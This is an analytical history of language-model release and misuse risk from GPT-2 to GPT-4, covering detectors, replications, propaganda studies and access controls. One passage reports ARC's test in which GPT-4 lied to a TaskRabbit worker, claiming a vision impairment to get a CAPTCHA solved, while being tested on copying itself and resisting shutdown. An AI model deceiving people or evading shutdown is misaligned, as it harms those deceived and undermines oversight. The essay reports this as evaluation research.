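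The experiment showed that someone with a few long documents and some technical skill could produce large amounts of passable extremist text. Nobody had yet tested whether this text would persuade anyone to join an extremist group, and the Middlebury team was still planning a survey on whether readers could distinguish it from text written by people. Extremist groups already had plenty of human-written propaganda, including the documents used in the experiment.

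### Detectors and their limits

If websites could recognise machine-written text, they could remove it, and publishing GPT-2 would be less risky. OpenAI's first detector, from May, used only the frequency of words and pairs of words. On a test where guessing would score 50%, it scored 88% on the smallest model's text but only 74% on the full model's. In November OpenAI published a much better detector, built on RoBERTa, a language model designed to analyse text rather than write it. The new detector was about 95% accurate on the full model's text.

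The detector's accuracy fell below 90% on passages shorter than about 70 words, which includes a great many social media posts. A detector trained on a small model's text did badly on a larger model's. Accuracy also depended on how GPT-2 chose each word. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and the user can have it sample from all of them, sample only from the 40 most likely, or follow some other rule. A detector's accuracy could drop to about 50%, no better than guessing, on text produced under a rule it had not been trained on. Training on text produced under a mixture of rules helped.

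Fine-tuning also made generated text harder to detect. In one test, OpenAI used GPT-2 itself as the detector. It was 83% to 85% accurate, but this fell to 76% after the researchers fine-tuned the text-generating model on Amazon reviews. The Middlebury team likewise found that a detector built for fake news missed most of their extremist texts.

Even 95% accuracy is too low for a detector on a large website. Suppose a site receives a million posts, 10,000 of them written by a machine, and its detector correctly classifies 95% of each kind. It flags 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 written by people, so more than four-fifths of its flags are wrong. OpenAI estimated that a practical system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. At 99.9%, the detector would wrongly flag only 990 posts.

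The detector in the Middlebury test missed most machine text, but it could still be useful because it almost never flagged human writing. The team pointed out that if it flagged even one or two per cent of the posts from a suspicious network of accounts, investigators would have good reason to look further. Solaiman and colleagues expected websites to rely mainly on clues outside the text, such as how fast an account posts or how many accounts share an internet address. Companies already used these clues against human propagandists, and better machine writing does not remove them.

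### The replications

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. Most did not publish their models, and three projects show why some groups published and others did not.

Buck Shlegeris persuaded Connor Leahy, a German undergraduate, not to publish his copy of GPT-2. Leahy had never used this type of model before and spent about 200 hours on the work. The computing would have cost about $43,000, but Google gave it to him free under a programme for researchers. He nearly gave up because the machines he had been lent were too small, but Google offered him bigger ones when he mentioned GPT-2 in his feedback. Shevlane attributes this generosity to competition between Google and Nvidia, which each wanted researchers to write code for its own hardware. Leahy's model turned out to be much weaker than the original, so he withheld less than he and others believed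 at the time.

Zellers's team, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, announced its model, Grover, in late May. The researchers had trained it on news articles, and users could steer it with a headline and a web address. In their tests, readers trusted its propaganda more than human-written propaganda. The team withheld the largest version from the public but gave it to researchers who asked by email, after doing little more than searching the web for their names.

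Zellers believed that the greatest danger was not releasing such models, because researchers would then have no defence when an adversary built one. As evidence, he showed that Grover, adapted as a detector, recognised text from Grover models with 92% accuracy. Solaiman and colleagues replied that publication also helps people who misuse the models, and that such defences can fail. Their own results also weaken Zellers's argument, because RoBERTa, which cannot readily write fake news, detected GPT-2's text better than a version of GPT-2 of equal size did. Researchers need a large sample of a model's writing to train such a detector, and OpenAI had published one in May without releasing the larger models. However, researchers do need the weights to prepare for fine-tuned versions, and detectors performed worst on text from those versions.

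On 22 August, two days after OpenAI's third release, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen published OpenGPT-2 and its weights. They had recently been graduate students at Brown University, and their copy was the first freely available model roughly equal to the full GPT-2. They used about $500,000 worth of free computing from Google, most of it wasted on nine further attempts that were no better than the first. Gokaslan thought a patient person could make such a copy for under $10,000, a tenth of Howard's estimate in February. In September Salesforce published a slightly larger model, CTRL, which could write in a style the user chose, such as that of an online conspiracy-theory forum.

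Shevlane estimated that the staged release kept a model of this quality out of malicious hands for about four to seven months, close to what both Howard and Zelikman had expected. OpenAI completed the staged release in November, partly because withholding the model no longer achieved much. A senior employee told Shevlane that the copies had contributed to the decision, while OpenAI said publicly that it wanted to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

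Clark suspected that the slow release provoked people into copying GPT-2. In the interviews, Leahy said that the air of mystery and danger had made the project more attractive. But the Grover and OpenGPT-2 teams had both wanted to study GPT-2, and built their own models when they could not get adequate access. OpenAI might have avoided some of the copying by sharing the model with more researchers, without publishing it to everyone.

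### How the forecast aged

In his 2024 essay, Clark wrote that all four misuses OpenAI had named in February 2019, from fake news to phishing, had happened, but mostly with much better models that appeared much later. He cited no cases or figures, so this is only the judgment of a well-placed participant, though it is more credible because it goes against his own earlier position.

The forecast was therefore right that the misuses would occur, at least with language models in general, but wrong about when. Although the announcement gave no date, withholding a model for some months makes sense only if the danger is near, and Clark confirmed that OpenAI had thought the misuses imminent. Precautions cannot explain the delay, because anyone could download OpenGPT-2 from August 2019 and GPT-2 itself from November, yet the misuses did not appear until there were better models. However, a government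 could have used GPT-2 without anyone finding out.

Clark also judged the effects less severe than OpenAI had feared, at least up to 2024. "The internet still has integrity", he wrote. The forecast was partly right about scale. Machines did come to produce enormous quantities of text, but Clark thought the most disruptive result was low-grade material that people published to make money online. OpenAI had not listed this. It had asked what malicious people would do, and someone who fills a website with worthless articles to sell advertising may intend no harm.

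Clark explains the errors by saying that he and his colleagues had imagined what an "evil OpenAI" would do with the technology, but few organisations have that much skill and money. Misuse spread only when companies offered language models through interfaces simple enough for anyone to use. Nine months of study had brought the forecast closer to this outcome. In November 2019, Solaiman and colleagues wrote that it was still hard to produce convincing messages with GPT-2 unless a person checked them. They added that an easy public tool could one day make misuse possible for unskilled people, though they could not say when.

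Clark also argued that nobody can control a technology that becomes over a hundred times cheaper in five years. He put the cost of training a model like GPT-2 at no more than $100,000 in 2019 and about $500 in 2024. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the 2024 cost at about $20. Clark's argument is strong against withholding such a model for good, but weaker against a nine-month delay, which OpenAI meant as time to prepare.

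### The dispute of March 2025

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early March 2025, explains that the company once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental task a person can, to arrive in a sudden leap. On that view, developers have to practise for it by treating present systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", and the document gives GPT-2 as the example. By 2025 the company expected gradual progress and preferred to release systems and learn from their use.

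Miles Brundage, who had taken part in the GPT-2 decision and later led OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting history. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that Brundage said OpenAI had released GPT-2 step by step and shared what it learned each time, the same approach it now presented as new. He denied that any of this had depended on expecting a sudden leap. He was most worried about the burden of proof, because he thought the document treated concerns as alarmist unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. He called this "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems".

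The evidence from 2019 mostly supports Brundage. OpenAI gave misuse of language models as its reason, and the senior employee whom Shevlane interviewed expected rapid progress but did not mention a leap. The company's account is right in one respect. The same employee described the decision as practice for more dangerous systems, which meant taking more care than GPT-2 alone seemed to need. Brundage's description also fits the months from May onwards better than February, when OpenAI had no published schedule and no partners.

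OpenAI's caution could have been reasonable even if the feared harm never came. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, granted that GPT-2 had done no harm, but argued that the concerns look silly only in hindsight. In February 2019 nobody knew what would happen once the public had the model, and critics were demanding the full weights immediately. Mowshowitz overstated the case when he said that OpenAI had tested the danger while it could still switch the model off, because OpenAI could not withdraw the versions it had published. But it did hold back the strongest version while it looked for misuse of the weaker ones, which delayed access for researchers and honest users by nine months. Given how little anyone knew, that delay was defensible. The narrow access for researchers was harder to defend, because broader access would have produced more of the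 evidence that OpenAI was delaying the release to gather.

Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that learning from releases works best when each system differs only slightly from the one before. The GPT-2 models nearly met this condition because they were the same design in four sizes.

### Effects on publication norms

OpenAI had also hoped to change how researchers publish. In March 2019 it held a dinner with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of AI companies and other organisations. The guests disagreed about whether company laboratories should check papers for malicious uses before publication. One senior manager left wanting to add such a check to their laboratory's review. In June the two organisations began a joint project on publication norms. Salesforce consulted the Partnership about CTRL beforehand but still published it, so discussing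 risks did not always lead to restraint.

Experts remained divided over the example OpenAI had set. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that the staged release had done little good because others could copy the model so easily, but that it might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, praised OpenAI's intention but questioned the publicity around the release.

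A larger change came in 2020 at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, but GPT-2 was not its direct cause. The organisers began asking authors to add a statement on how their work might affect society, and sending papers that raised ethical concerns to special reviewers. Shevlane traces the statements to a 2018 proposal by Brent Hecht and colleagues, made before GPT-2. The ethics reviews followed complaints about papers at the 2019 conference, including one on generating a picture of a person's face from a recording of their voice.

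About 90% of the papers in 2020 included a substantive statement, averaging seven sentences. Thirteen papers went to ethical review, and the conference rejected four. Some authors resented the task, and one said in a survey, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." In 2021 the organisers replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist. Shevlane concluded that the system mainly taught researchers to think and write about consequences. It did little to control the spread of risky models, and reviewers who objected to a paper usually asked for different wording.

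OpenAI's example had more influence on companies. Hugging Face, which made conversational software, and the Israeli company AI21 both held back their larger models until OpenAI had published its own, although AI21 thought the fear of fake news was exaggerated. In early 2020 Google and Microsoft each announced a language model larger than GPT-2 and withheld the weights. Google cited safety and bias, and the OpenAI employee told Shevlane that Microsoft had acted out of concern about the risks of text generation. He thought OpenAI had drawn enough attention to misuse to change the press coverage a company could expect. Companies could also act on such concerns more easily than universities, because they had lawyers, publicity staff and the authority to stop an employee from publishing.

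OpenAI used a staged release again in 2021 for CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions. The company's staff had worried that CLIP could be used for surveillance. After the first versions came out, people began using it to steer programs that generate pictures, a use the company had not focused on.

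## GPT-3 from 2020 to 2022: feared propaganda, observed spam

OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in May 2020, six months after it finished releasing GPT-2. The new model had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and it could often do a task after being given a few examples in the prompt, the text a user types in. Users could get GPT-3 to write in a particular style by giving it a few sample paragraphs, while GPT-2 needed hours of further training.

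### OpenAI's own assessment

In the paper describing GPT-3, OpenAI's researchers considered which harmful activities the model might help with, who might attempt them, and what would make them worthwhile. They listed misinformation, spam, phishing, abuse of legal and governmental processes, fraudulent academic essays, and pretexting, in which a fraudster invents a story to win someone's trust. Many of these activities need people who can write well, and a good model could do the writing instead.

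The researchers also tested whether people could tell the model's news stories from real ones. They took 25 headlines with subheadings from the news site Newser and had models of several sizes write stories of about 200 words for them. A program selected the stories, so nobody could pick the best. For each model, about 80 Americans read a mixture of real and generated stories and judged whether a person or a machine had written each one.

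| Model | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Deliberately bad model, for comparison | 86% |
| 125 million parameters | 76% |
| 13 billion parameters | 55% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 52% |

Guessing would score 50%. Readers did no better when GPT-3's stories were about 500 words long. They had the most trouble with its account of a split in the United Methodist Church, which only 12% correctly identified as machine-written.

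OpenAI's researchers called this "a concerning milestone", but it matters less for propaganda than it may seem. The participants knew that a machine had written some of the stories and were looking for signs of it. In the GPT-2 surveys by Kreps and McCain, readers had no such warning, and none of them suspected a machine even though the model was much weaker. A reader can also think a person wrote a story and still not believe it.

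OpenAI sorted the people who might misuse GPT-3 into the same three tiers it had used in its GPT-2 study, and it kept monitoring forums. Since the early talk about GPT-2, its staff had seen fewer experiments and no successful use. This time OpenAI also asked professional threat analysts about skilled, often state-backed groups, which it could not monitor itself. The analysts had seen no discernible change in those groups' operations since GPT-2's release. They thought language models might not be worth a large investment, because nobody had convincingly shown that the models were better than existing ways of producing text, and because methods for controlling their output were still immature.

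The researchers thought unreliability was a further obstacle. Suppose a propagandist's bot writes 10,000 posts a day, and 1% of them are incoherent. Somebody has to read all 10,000 to find the 100 bad ones, so the bot saves the work of writing but not of checking. OpenAI concluded that the threat from less skilled groups was not immediate, but expected researchers to eventually build models consistent and controllable enough to interest malicious users more. This forecast was more careful than the one for GPT-2 because OpenAI named the improvement that would make misuse more likely.

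### Why OpenAI sold access instead of publishing the weights

In June 2020 OpenAI began offering GPT-3 through an API to a limited group of customers and researchers. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing the weights. Selling access would help pay for its research. Only big companies could have run such a large and expensive model themselves, but smaller ones could afford the API. And OpenAI could respond to misuse by changing or ending a customer's access.

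Only the last of these is a safety reason, and it does not depend on anyone predicting the misuse correctly. The need for revenue would have favoured an API even if GPT-3 had been harmless, so the choice is weak evidence of how dangerous OpenAI believed the model to be. OpenAI's rules for customers are better evidence, because they meant turning away business. Developers had to pass a review before launching an application, and OpenAI asked them how open-ended it was, who would use it and how they would deal with misuse. It was wary of applications that let anybody generate large amounts of text from any prompt. It banned harassment, intentional deception, radicalization, spam and astroturfing.

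### Tests of extremist text and propaganda

OpenAI gave early access to GPT-3 to the terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute, which had fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writings the year before. That fine-tuning had taken 10 to 12 hours on a modest rented computer, and each resulting model could imitate only one kind of text. *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (McGuffie and Newhouse, 2020) found that GPT-3 needed no such fine-tuning.

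In one test, they asked GPT-3 about QAnon, the conspiracy theory that a secret cabal runs the world. Its answers were neutral, including one that there was no evidence that "Q" was a military intelligence official. The researchers then put three questions with conspiratorial answers in the prompt and asked again. This time GPT-3 gave a believer's answers, even to questions the examples had not covered. It also produced manifestos and imitations of threads from a defunct neo-Nazi forum, in which several users encouraged one another. The samples in their paper came from the first or second attempt at each prompt.

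McGuffie and Newhouse were particularly worried about the fake forums. Research on radicalization suggested that people are drawn in by a sense of belonging to a large movement, and a model could simulate a crowd. They considered OpenAI's safeguards strong, but thought efficient misuse was likely if somebody built a similar model without such safeguards. Their experiment showed that GPT-3 could write extremist text, but it didn't test how the text affected readers. They recommended a survey of whether people would find such text believable and effective, and acknowledged that extremists' distrust of outsiders might make it less effective.

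Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) showed GPT-3's text to readers. Their report, *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, published in May 2021, covers six tasks from real disinformation campaigns. GPT-3 was best at writing many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial, with little human help. It could also rewrite news articles with a new slant and write longer stories to fit a worldview, though it wrote these stories most consistently after fine-tuning. It easily imitated the cryptic style of QAnon, but the researchers did not know how followers would react. With human guidance, it produced messages aimed at particular religious or racial groups within minutes.

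The researchers got the best results when a person wrote the prompts and checked the output. In an article about a protest near the White House, GPT-3 called the president "Mayor Trump", according to Breaking Defense's *Researchers Warn Of ‘Dangerous’ Artificial Intelligence-Generated Disinformation At Scale* (2021). After an editor removed such mistakes, most of the researchers' colleagues had difficulty telling whether a machine had written the article. Axios quoted the team's judgement that "no currently existing autonomous system could replace the entirety of the IRA", the Internet Research Agency, which had run Russia's propaganda campaign during the 2016 American election.

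For the last task, persuasion, the researchers had GPT-3 write short messages for and against withdrawing troops from Afghanistan and imposing sanctions on China, then chose which ones to use. Dunhill (2021) reported in *AI Writes False News Remarkably Well With Little Human Input* that the 1,171 Americans they surveyed found the messages at least somewhat convincing 63% of the time, or 70% when they already agreed. CSET reported that the percentage of people opposed to sanctions on China doubled among those who had read five messages against sanctions.

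That result is hard to interpret. According to the researchers, Breaking Defense reported, these readers were 50% more likely to oppose sanctions than a control group, rather than twice as likely. Either increase could mean a small or a large number of people, depending on how many opposed sanctions to begin with. Micah Musser, one of the researchers, stressed that nobody knew how long the effect lasted.

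The test also did not establish uplift, which would require a comparison with propaganda written by people. A later experiment, described in Stanford HAI's *The Disinformation Machine*, made that comparison. About a quarter of people who had read no propaganda agreed with claims such as "most American drone strikes in the Middle East have targeted civilians". Agreement rose to 47% among people who read real propaganda written by people, and to 43% among those who read GPT-3's version. GPT-3 could therefore produce propaganda of roughly the same quality for less money, which helps only propagandists for whom writing is a large part of the cost.

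Some of the press coverage ignored these limits. The Next Web's *GPT-3’s ability to ‘write disinformation’ is being wildly overstated by the media* (2021) objected to a *Wired* headline announcing that GPT-3 could "dupe human readers", and argued that reporters were confusing potential harm with real harm. The researchers had been more careful, calling automated disinformation plausible but not inevitable. Asked whether anyone was already using language models this way, Musser said it would not surprise him, but "we don't have a good way to know for sure".

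### Critics who worried about ordinary use

Other researchers thought this attention to propagandists neglected harms that could occur without a malicious user. The linguist Emily Bender, the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and two colleagues made the best-known case in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, published in March 2021. Gebru had lost her job at Google a few months earlier. VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI’s GPT-3* reported that Google had fired her, in part over a paper on large language models, while Google maintained that she had resigned.

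Bender, Gebru and their colleagues argued that training ever larger models used a lot of energy, and that the people most exposed to climate change would benefit from the models least. They also argued that a huge collection of web pages does not represent humanity, because young people and people in rich countries write much more of the internet than others, and harassment drives some groups off it. They warned that a model trained on such text would repeat its prejudices, and that nobody could examine so large a collection closely enough to know what was in it.

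Their third concern was misplaced trust. They argued that a language model strings words together according to how often they occur together, without reference to meaning, and so they called it a "stochastic parrot" (stochastic means governed by chance). Readers supply the meaning themselves and may trust an answer because it is fluent. They gave the example of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested in 2017 after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". They also discussed misuse, citing McGuffie and Newhouse on extremist forums, but it was a small part of their argument.

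There was already evidence of bias in GPT-3, some of it from OpenAI. Its researchers had found that for 83% of 388 occupations, GPT-3 was more likely to follow a phrase such as "The detective was a" with a male word than a female one. It also used words like "terrorism" more often about Islam than about other religions. These tests measured the model's text, not harm to people. But the bias could easily lead to harm, since an honest company could pass it on to its customers without noticing. When OpenAI reviewed applications, it could catch a spammer more easily than this kind of bias.

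In December 2021 Laura Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, brought both kinds of concern into one list. Their *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) sorts risks into six areas and labels each risk "observed" or "anticipated", depending on whether there was already evidence of it in the world. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a review of many such lists, gives the six areas of a later version:

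- discrimination, hate speech and exclusion
- information hazards, such as leaks of private data
- misinformation from a model that is simply wrong
- malicious uses
- harms from the way people interact with chatbots
- environmental and socioeconomic harms

That version labels all four risks in the first area "observed": stereotypes and unfair discrimination, offensive language, norms that exclude some people, and worse performance for some languages and groups. This supports the view that bias deserved immediate attention. But the labels partly depend on who can collect the evidence. Any researcher with access to a model can test it for stereotypes, whereas evidence of misuse is mostly in the records of the company that runs it. When Weidinger and colleagues wrote, OpenAI had not yet published a general account of what its records contained.

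### What OpenAI saw

In March 2022, OpenAI reported in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* that it had detected and stopped "hundreds of actors" who tried to misuse GPT-3. The company had prepared mainly for misleading political content and for malware written with Codex, its code-writing model, but the attempts it found covered a much wider range. Its two examples were spam advertising dubious medical products and role-playing of racist fantasies.

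| What people had feared | What OpenAI reported in March 2022 |
|---|---|
| Propaganda campaigns | A continuing concern, but no cases described and no count |
| Long false articles | Limits on the length of output made little difference to rule-breaking; short posts might be the greater risk |
| Spam | Found, and more prominent than the first risk assessment had suggested |
| Extremist recruitment | Racist role-playing, but no recruitment described |
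| Malware | An early focus, but no cases described |
| Phishing, academic cheating, abuse of legal processes | Not discussed |

OpenAI had named spam as a possible misuse in 2019 and banned it from the API in 2020, so it had foreseen spam but misjudged how it ranked among the risks. OpenAI said it had not anticipated some misuses and had not expected others to be so common. The racist role-playing was closer to a real surprise. McGuffie and Newhouse had shown that GPT-3 could write such text, but they expected extremists to use it on other people, while these users apparently wanted it for themselves.

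OpenAI was also wrong about the form propaganda would take. It had limited the length of GPT-3's output because some earlier influence campaigns had used long, human-written articles. After a trial with longer texts, it concluded that short posts, which could amplify a misleading story, might matter more. Zelikman had made much the same argument about GPT-2 in 2019, and CSET's researchers had found that GPT-3 was best at short messages.

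OpenAI is the only source for all of this. It said it was exploring ways to share statistics on incidents, but it gave no breakdown of the hundreds of cases. Those cases were attempts that OpenAI stopped, so they don't show how much spam got through or whether anyone bought the medicines. The account is good evidence that these misuses occurred, but weak on their scale and severity.

### How much access control explains

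OpenAI's restrictions could explain why it saw so little propaganda. Until late 2021, applicants had to join a waiting list, and a state agency could hardly state its real purpose on the application. But OpenAI prohibited both spam and astroturfing, and spammers tried anyway. Its defences were at first better suited to political content than to spam. That may have deterred some propagandists, but it should also have helped OpenAI catch those who tried.

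Spam may also be easier to detect than propaganda, because a seller of fake remedies wants many ads for the same product, while a careful propagandist may ask for a few dozen ordinary-looking political comments. OpenAI could also see only its own customers' activity. CSET's researchers thought that China or Russia could build a similar system, and OpenAI would have had no record of how they used it.

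Anyone could download GPT-2 from November 2019, yet by mid-2020 OpenAI's analysts had seen no change in the operations of the most capable groups. Access control cannot explain this, and weak demand is a more likely reason. But GPT-3 was much better than GPT-2, so this evidence does not show what propagandists would have done with GPT-3's weights.

Access control probably limited the damage spammers did through the API. Spam was probably more prominent than propaganda because far more people want cheap text to sell something online than to run a foreign influence campaign. Even in 2023, *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* listed whether propagandists would invest in AI among the "critical unknowns".

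Later evidence supports the safety case for an API more directly. OpenAI (2024) reported that it and Microsoft had disrupted several state-backed hacking groups that were using the later models GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. OpenAI could not have done this if it had published the weights. However, the groups had already gained access, which shows the limits of screening.

### EleutherAI's case for release

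Connor Leahy, the student who had withheld his copy of GPT-2 in 2019, came to the opposite conclusion about GPT-3. In July 2020 he, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out to replicate GPT-3 openly. In 2021 the group published GPT-Neo and GPT-J, with up to 6 billion parameters, and in early 2022 it published a model with 20 billion.

EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model?*, published in June 2021, argues that releasing large language models contributes to safety. The group thought that very powerful future AI might be a scaled-up version of these models, so researchers should study them before they became dangerous. Some of that work, such as finding out how a model reaches its answers, requires the weights. An API was a poor substitute, and few researchers could get access even to that. OpenAI had tens of thousands of applicants for its academic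 programme and at first accepted very few.

EleutherAI also argued that OpenAI did more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 when it published its paper, because the paper showed how simple such a model was to build. It expected the most dangerous 1% of misusers to cause nearly all the harm, and thought these people had enough money to build their own models. It called language models a "Photoshop for text" and accused large companies of security theatre. It argued that these companies gave up little by putting a model behind a commercial API, while troll farms and recommendation algorithms did more harm.

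The argument for research is the strongest, and it does not depend on the other two. The claim that almost anybody could copy GPT-3 was premature. EleutherAI's largest model by early 2022 was about a ninth of GPT-3's size, and Meta did not release a model of equal size until May 2022, two years after OpenAI's paper. Withholding the training code probably caused only a little of this delay. *Publication decisions for large language models* estimates that published code would have saved EleutherAI about two months on its largest model and Meta about two weeks.

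The claim about the worst 1% is compatible with what OpenAI later saw. An API stops ordinary spammers, but that prevents little harm if spammers do much less harm than governments. However, EleutherAI offered no data for its percentages, and many small frauds can add up to a serious loss. It also inferred that GPT-3 was not "world-endingly dangerous" because the model already existed and no AI had taken over. That reasoning is sound for an AI takeover but irrelevant to spam. EleutherAI did rule out publishing a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do.

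### The shared principles of June 2022

OpenAI, AI21 Labs and Cohere, which all sold access to language models, agreed on a set of principles in June 2022. OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022) asks developers to prohibit misuse such as spam, fraud and astroturfing, and to enforce the ban, for example by monitoring use and approving applications before launch. It also asks them to reduce bias in training data, document known weaknesses, consult people of varied backgrounds and treat human reviewers of a model's output decently. The companies had thus adopted many of the critics' concerns in addition to their own about misuse. OpenAI had conceded that March that it could have filtered toxic text from GPT-3's training data more aggressively, and that it had at first regarded the model as an internal research project.

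Anthropic, Google and Microsoft issued statements of support, but the principles were voluntary and set no level of danger at which a company should hold a model back. OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs hoped the principles would also be useful to developers who published their models' weights, but much of the enforcement would not work once the weights were public. The principles also called on companies to publish what they learned about misuse, but did not specify which figures to release or when.

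## Spring 2023: GPT-4, the leak of LLaMA's weights and the call for a pause

Until late 2022, few people outside the technology industry had used a large language model. That November, Meta and OpenAI each put one online for anyone to try, and both companies misjudged how people would react.

### Galactica and ChatGPT

Meta had trained Galactica on data that included 48 million scientific papers. According to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023), Meta advertised the model as able to summarise research, solve mathematical problems and write encyclopaedia articles. Scientists who tried the public demonstration found that it also invented facts in convincing academic prose. *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*, a newsletter column from the following week, described the dispute between Michael Black of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems,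 who thought such authoritative-sounding errors dangerous, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who defended the model. Meta took the demonstration down after three days, and LeCun complained that it was "no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it".

Ross Taylor, who led the project, later explained the launch to Lambert in *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*. His team of about eight wanted to get ahead of OpenAI and thought a public demo was the fastest way to learn what people would ask. They expected some criticism and accepted the risk. They had also set the model to choose its words more freely, which improved the prose but made the citations less accurate. In a comment that Willison (2023) reproduced, Taylor said the overstretched team had released a base model "without checks", meaning a model that had not been further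 trained in how to respond to users. The team had relied on four disclaimers about invented answers.

Withdrawing the demonstration did little to prevent the harm Black feared, because ChatGPT appeared two weeks later with the same flaw. In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. In January 2026 the detection company GPTZero reported finding about 100 invented citations in 51 of the 4,841 papers accepted for the previous NeurIPS conference. Black was right that people would trust fluent text without checking it and that this would cause harm, though the harm was rare in the NeurIPS papers.

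ChatGPT was a version of GPT-3.5, a model that OpenAI had been selling through its API for most of a year. OpenAI had trained it further on people's ratings of its replies, to hold a conversation and refuse some requests. Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, reports that the company nearly dropped ChatGPT. The first testers did not know what to talk to it about, and OpenAI tried building specialist chatbots for professionals instead, but lacked the data. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the public launch as almost a last resort. Mark Chen, later its chief research officer, recalled on OpenAI's podcast that the company was still deciding the night before whether to release it.

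On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT as a "research preview". According to an account quoted by Willison (2023), many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not notice the release. Others bet on how many people would use it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT passed a million users in five days.

OpenAI had judged the risk mainly by comparing ChatGPT's answers with those of models already on sale. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, said that testers had found unwanted outputs, but only ones that GPT-3.5 also produced, so "it felt fine". John Schulman, a co-founder, said that invented facts were the biggest concern and that limited tests had shown ChatGPT to be slightly more accurate than earlier models.

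This was an argument from marginal risk, and it was probably correct about what the model could write. But it left out how many people would use a free chatbot that they didn't need to program. In OpenAI's own GPT-2 study, Solaiman and colleagues had said that an easy public tool might one day spread misuse to unskilled people. The assessment also left out OpenAI's competitors. Google reportedly declared a "code red" within weeks, and in January Microsoft agreed to invest up to $10 billion more in OpenAI.

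### How OpenAI assessed GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023, after what it described as six months of safety work. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes a system card, a document setting out the model's risks and what the company had done about them. The card is much more detailed than anything OpenAI published when it announced GPT-2.

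OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts in fields such as cybersecurity, chemistry, disinformation, nuclear risk and law. They served as a red team, which tries to make a model do harmful things. Many of them tested an early version of GPT-4 with few safeguards, so their results show roughly what the model could do for someone who got past its refusals.

The cybersecurity experts found that GPT-4 could explain flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at writing programs to exploit them. It wrote realistic phishing emails if the tester supplied background on the target. Testers looking at weapons found that it could sometimes save hours of research compared with a search engine, but its longer answers were often vague or wrong.

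One tester went further and tried to buy a chemical that GPT-4 had found. He had connected the model to several chemistry tools and used it to look for purchasable compounds similar to a harmless leukaemia drug. The supplier required a university or laboratory address, yet the package arrived at his home. OpenAI did not know whether the supplier had recognised him as a university researcher or had made a mistake. Such a test can reveal a weak point outside the model, but a single order cannot show how often suppliers make that mistake.

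OpenAI's testers could have missed other dangerous abilities, and they did not try to estimate how many people would misuse GPT-4. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that most of the testers had ties to English-speaking, Western countries, and that its way of choosing them had probably favoured the risks that academics and AI companies already worried about.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could survive without human help, a more speculative danger. ARC connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason in steps and delegate work to copies of itself. It then tested whether this system, given a rented server and a little money, could earn more money, copy itself and make itself harder to shut down. ARC also set smaller tasks, such as deceiving a particular person by email or installing another language model on a new server.

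GPT-4 failed at the overall task, but one episode became famous. The model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. ARC had instructed the model to write out its reasoning, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot. It then replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker gave it the answer to the CAPTCHA.

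The episode showed that GPT-4 could lie to a person when lying helped it complete a task. Its failure at the larger task is weaker evidence, because the testers may not have found the best way to use the model. ARC could not fine-tune GPT-4 and did not have the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. According to the system card, ARC needed to test the model with fine-tuning and test the final version before anyone could make a reliable judgement. OpenAI released GPT-4 without those tests, having concluded that it was "probably not yet capable" of surviving on its own.

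OpenAI also feared that competition would lead companies to lower their safety standards, so it recruited people with strong records in forecasting contests to predict how different launch plans would affect its rivals. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the pressure, as would a quieter announcement. The GPT-4 system card gives no probabilities, so the size of the effect they expected is unknown. The forecast can't be checked against events, because OpenAI launched GPT-4 only once, without the extra delay. By March the effect of GPT-4 would also have been hard to separate from that of ChatGPT. Anthropic released its chatbot Claude on the same day as GPT-4, and Google opened its chatbot, Bard, a week later, too soon for either to be a response.

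Evidence from the following year supported the findings on cybersecurity. The state-backed hackers whom OpenAI and Microsoft caught in early 2024 had mostly used the models to look things up, translate, fix code and draft phishing messages.

### The demand for a pause

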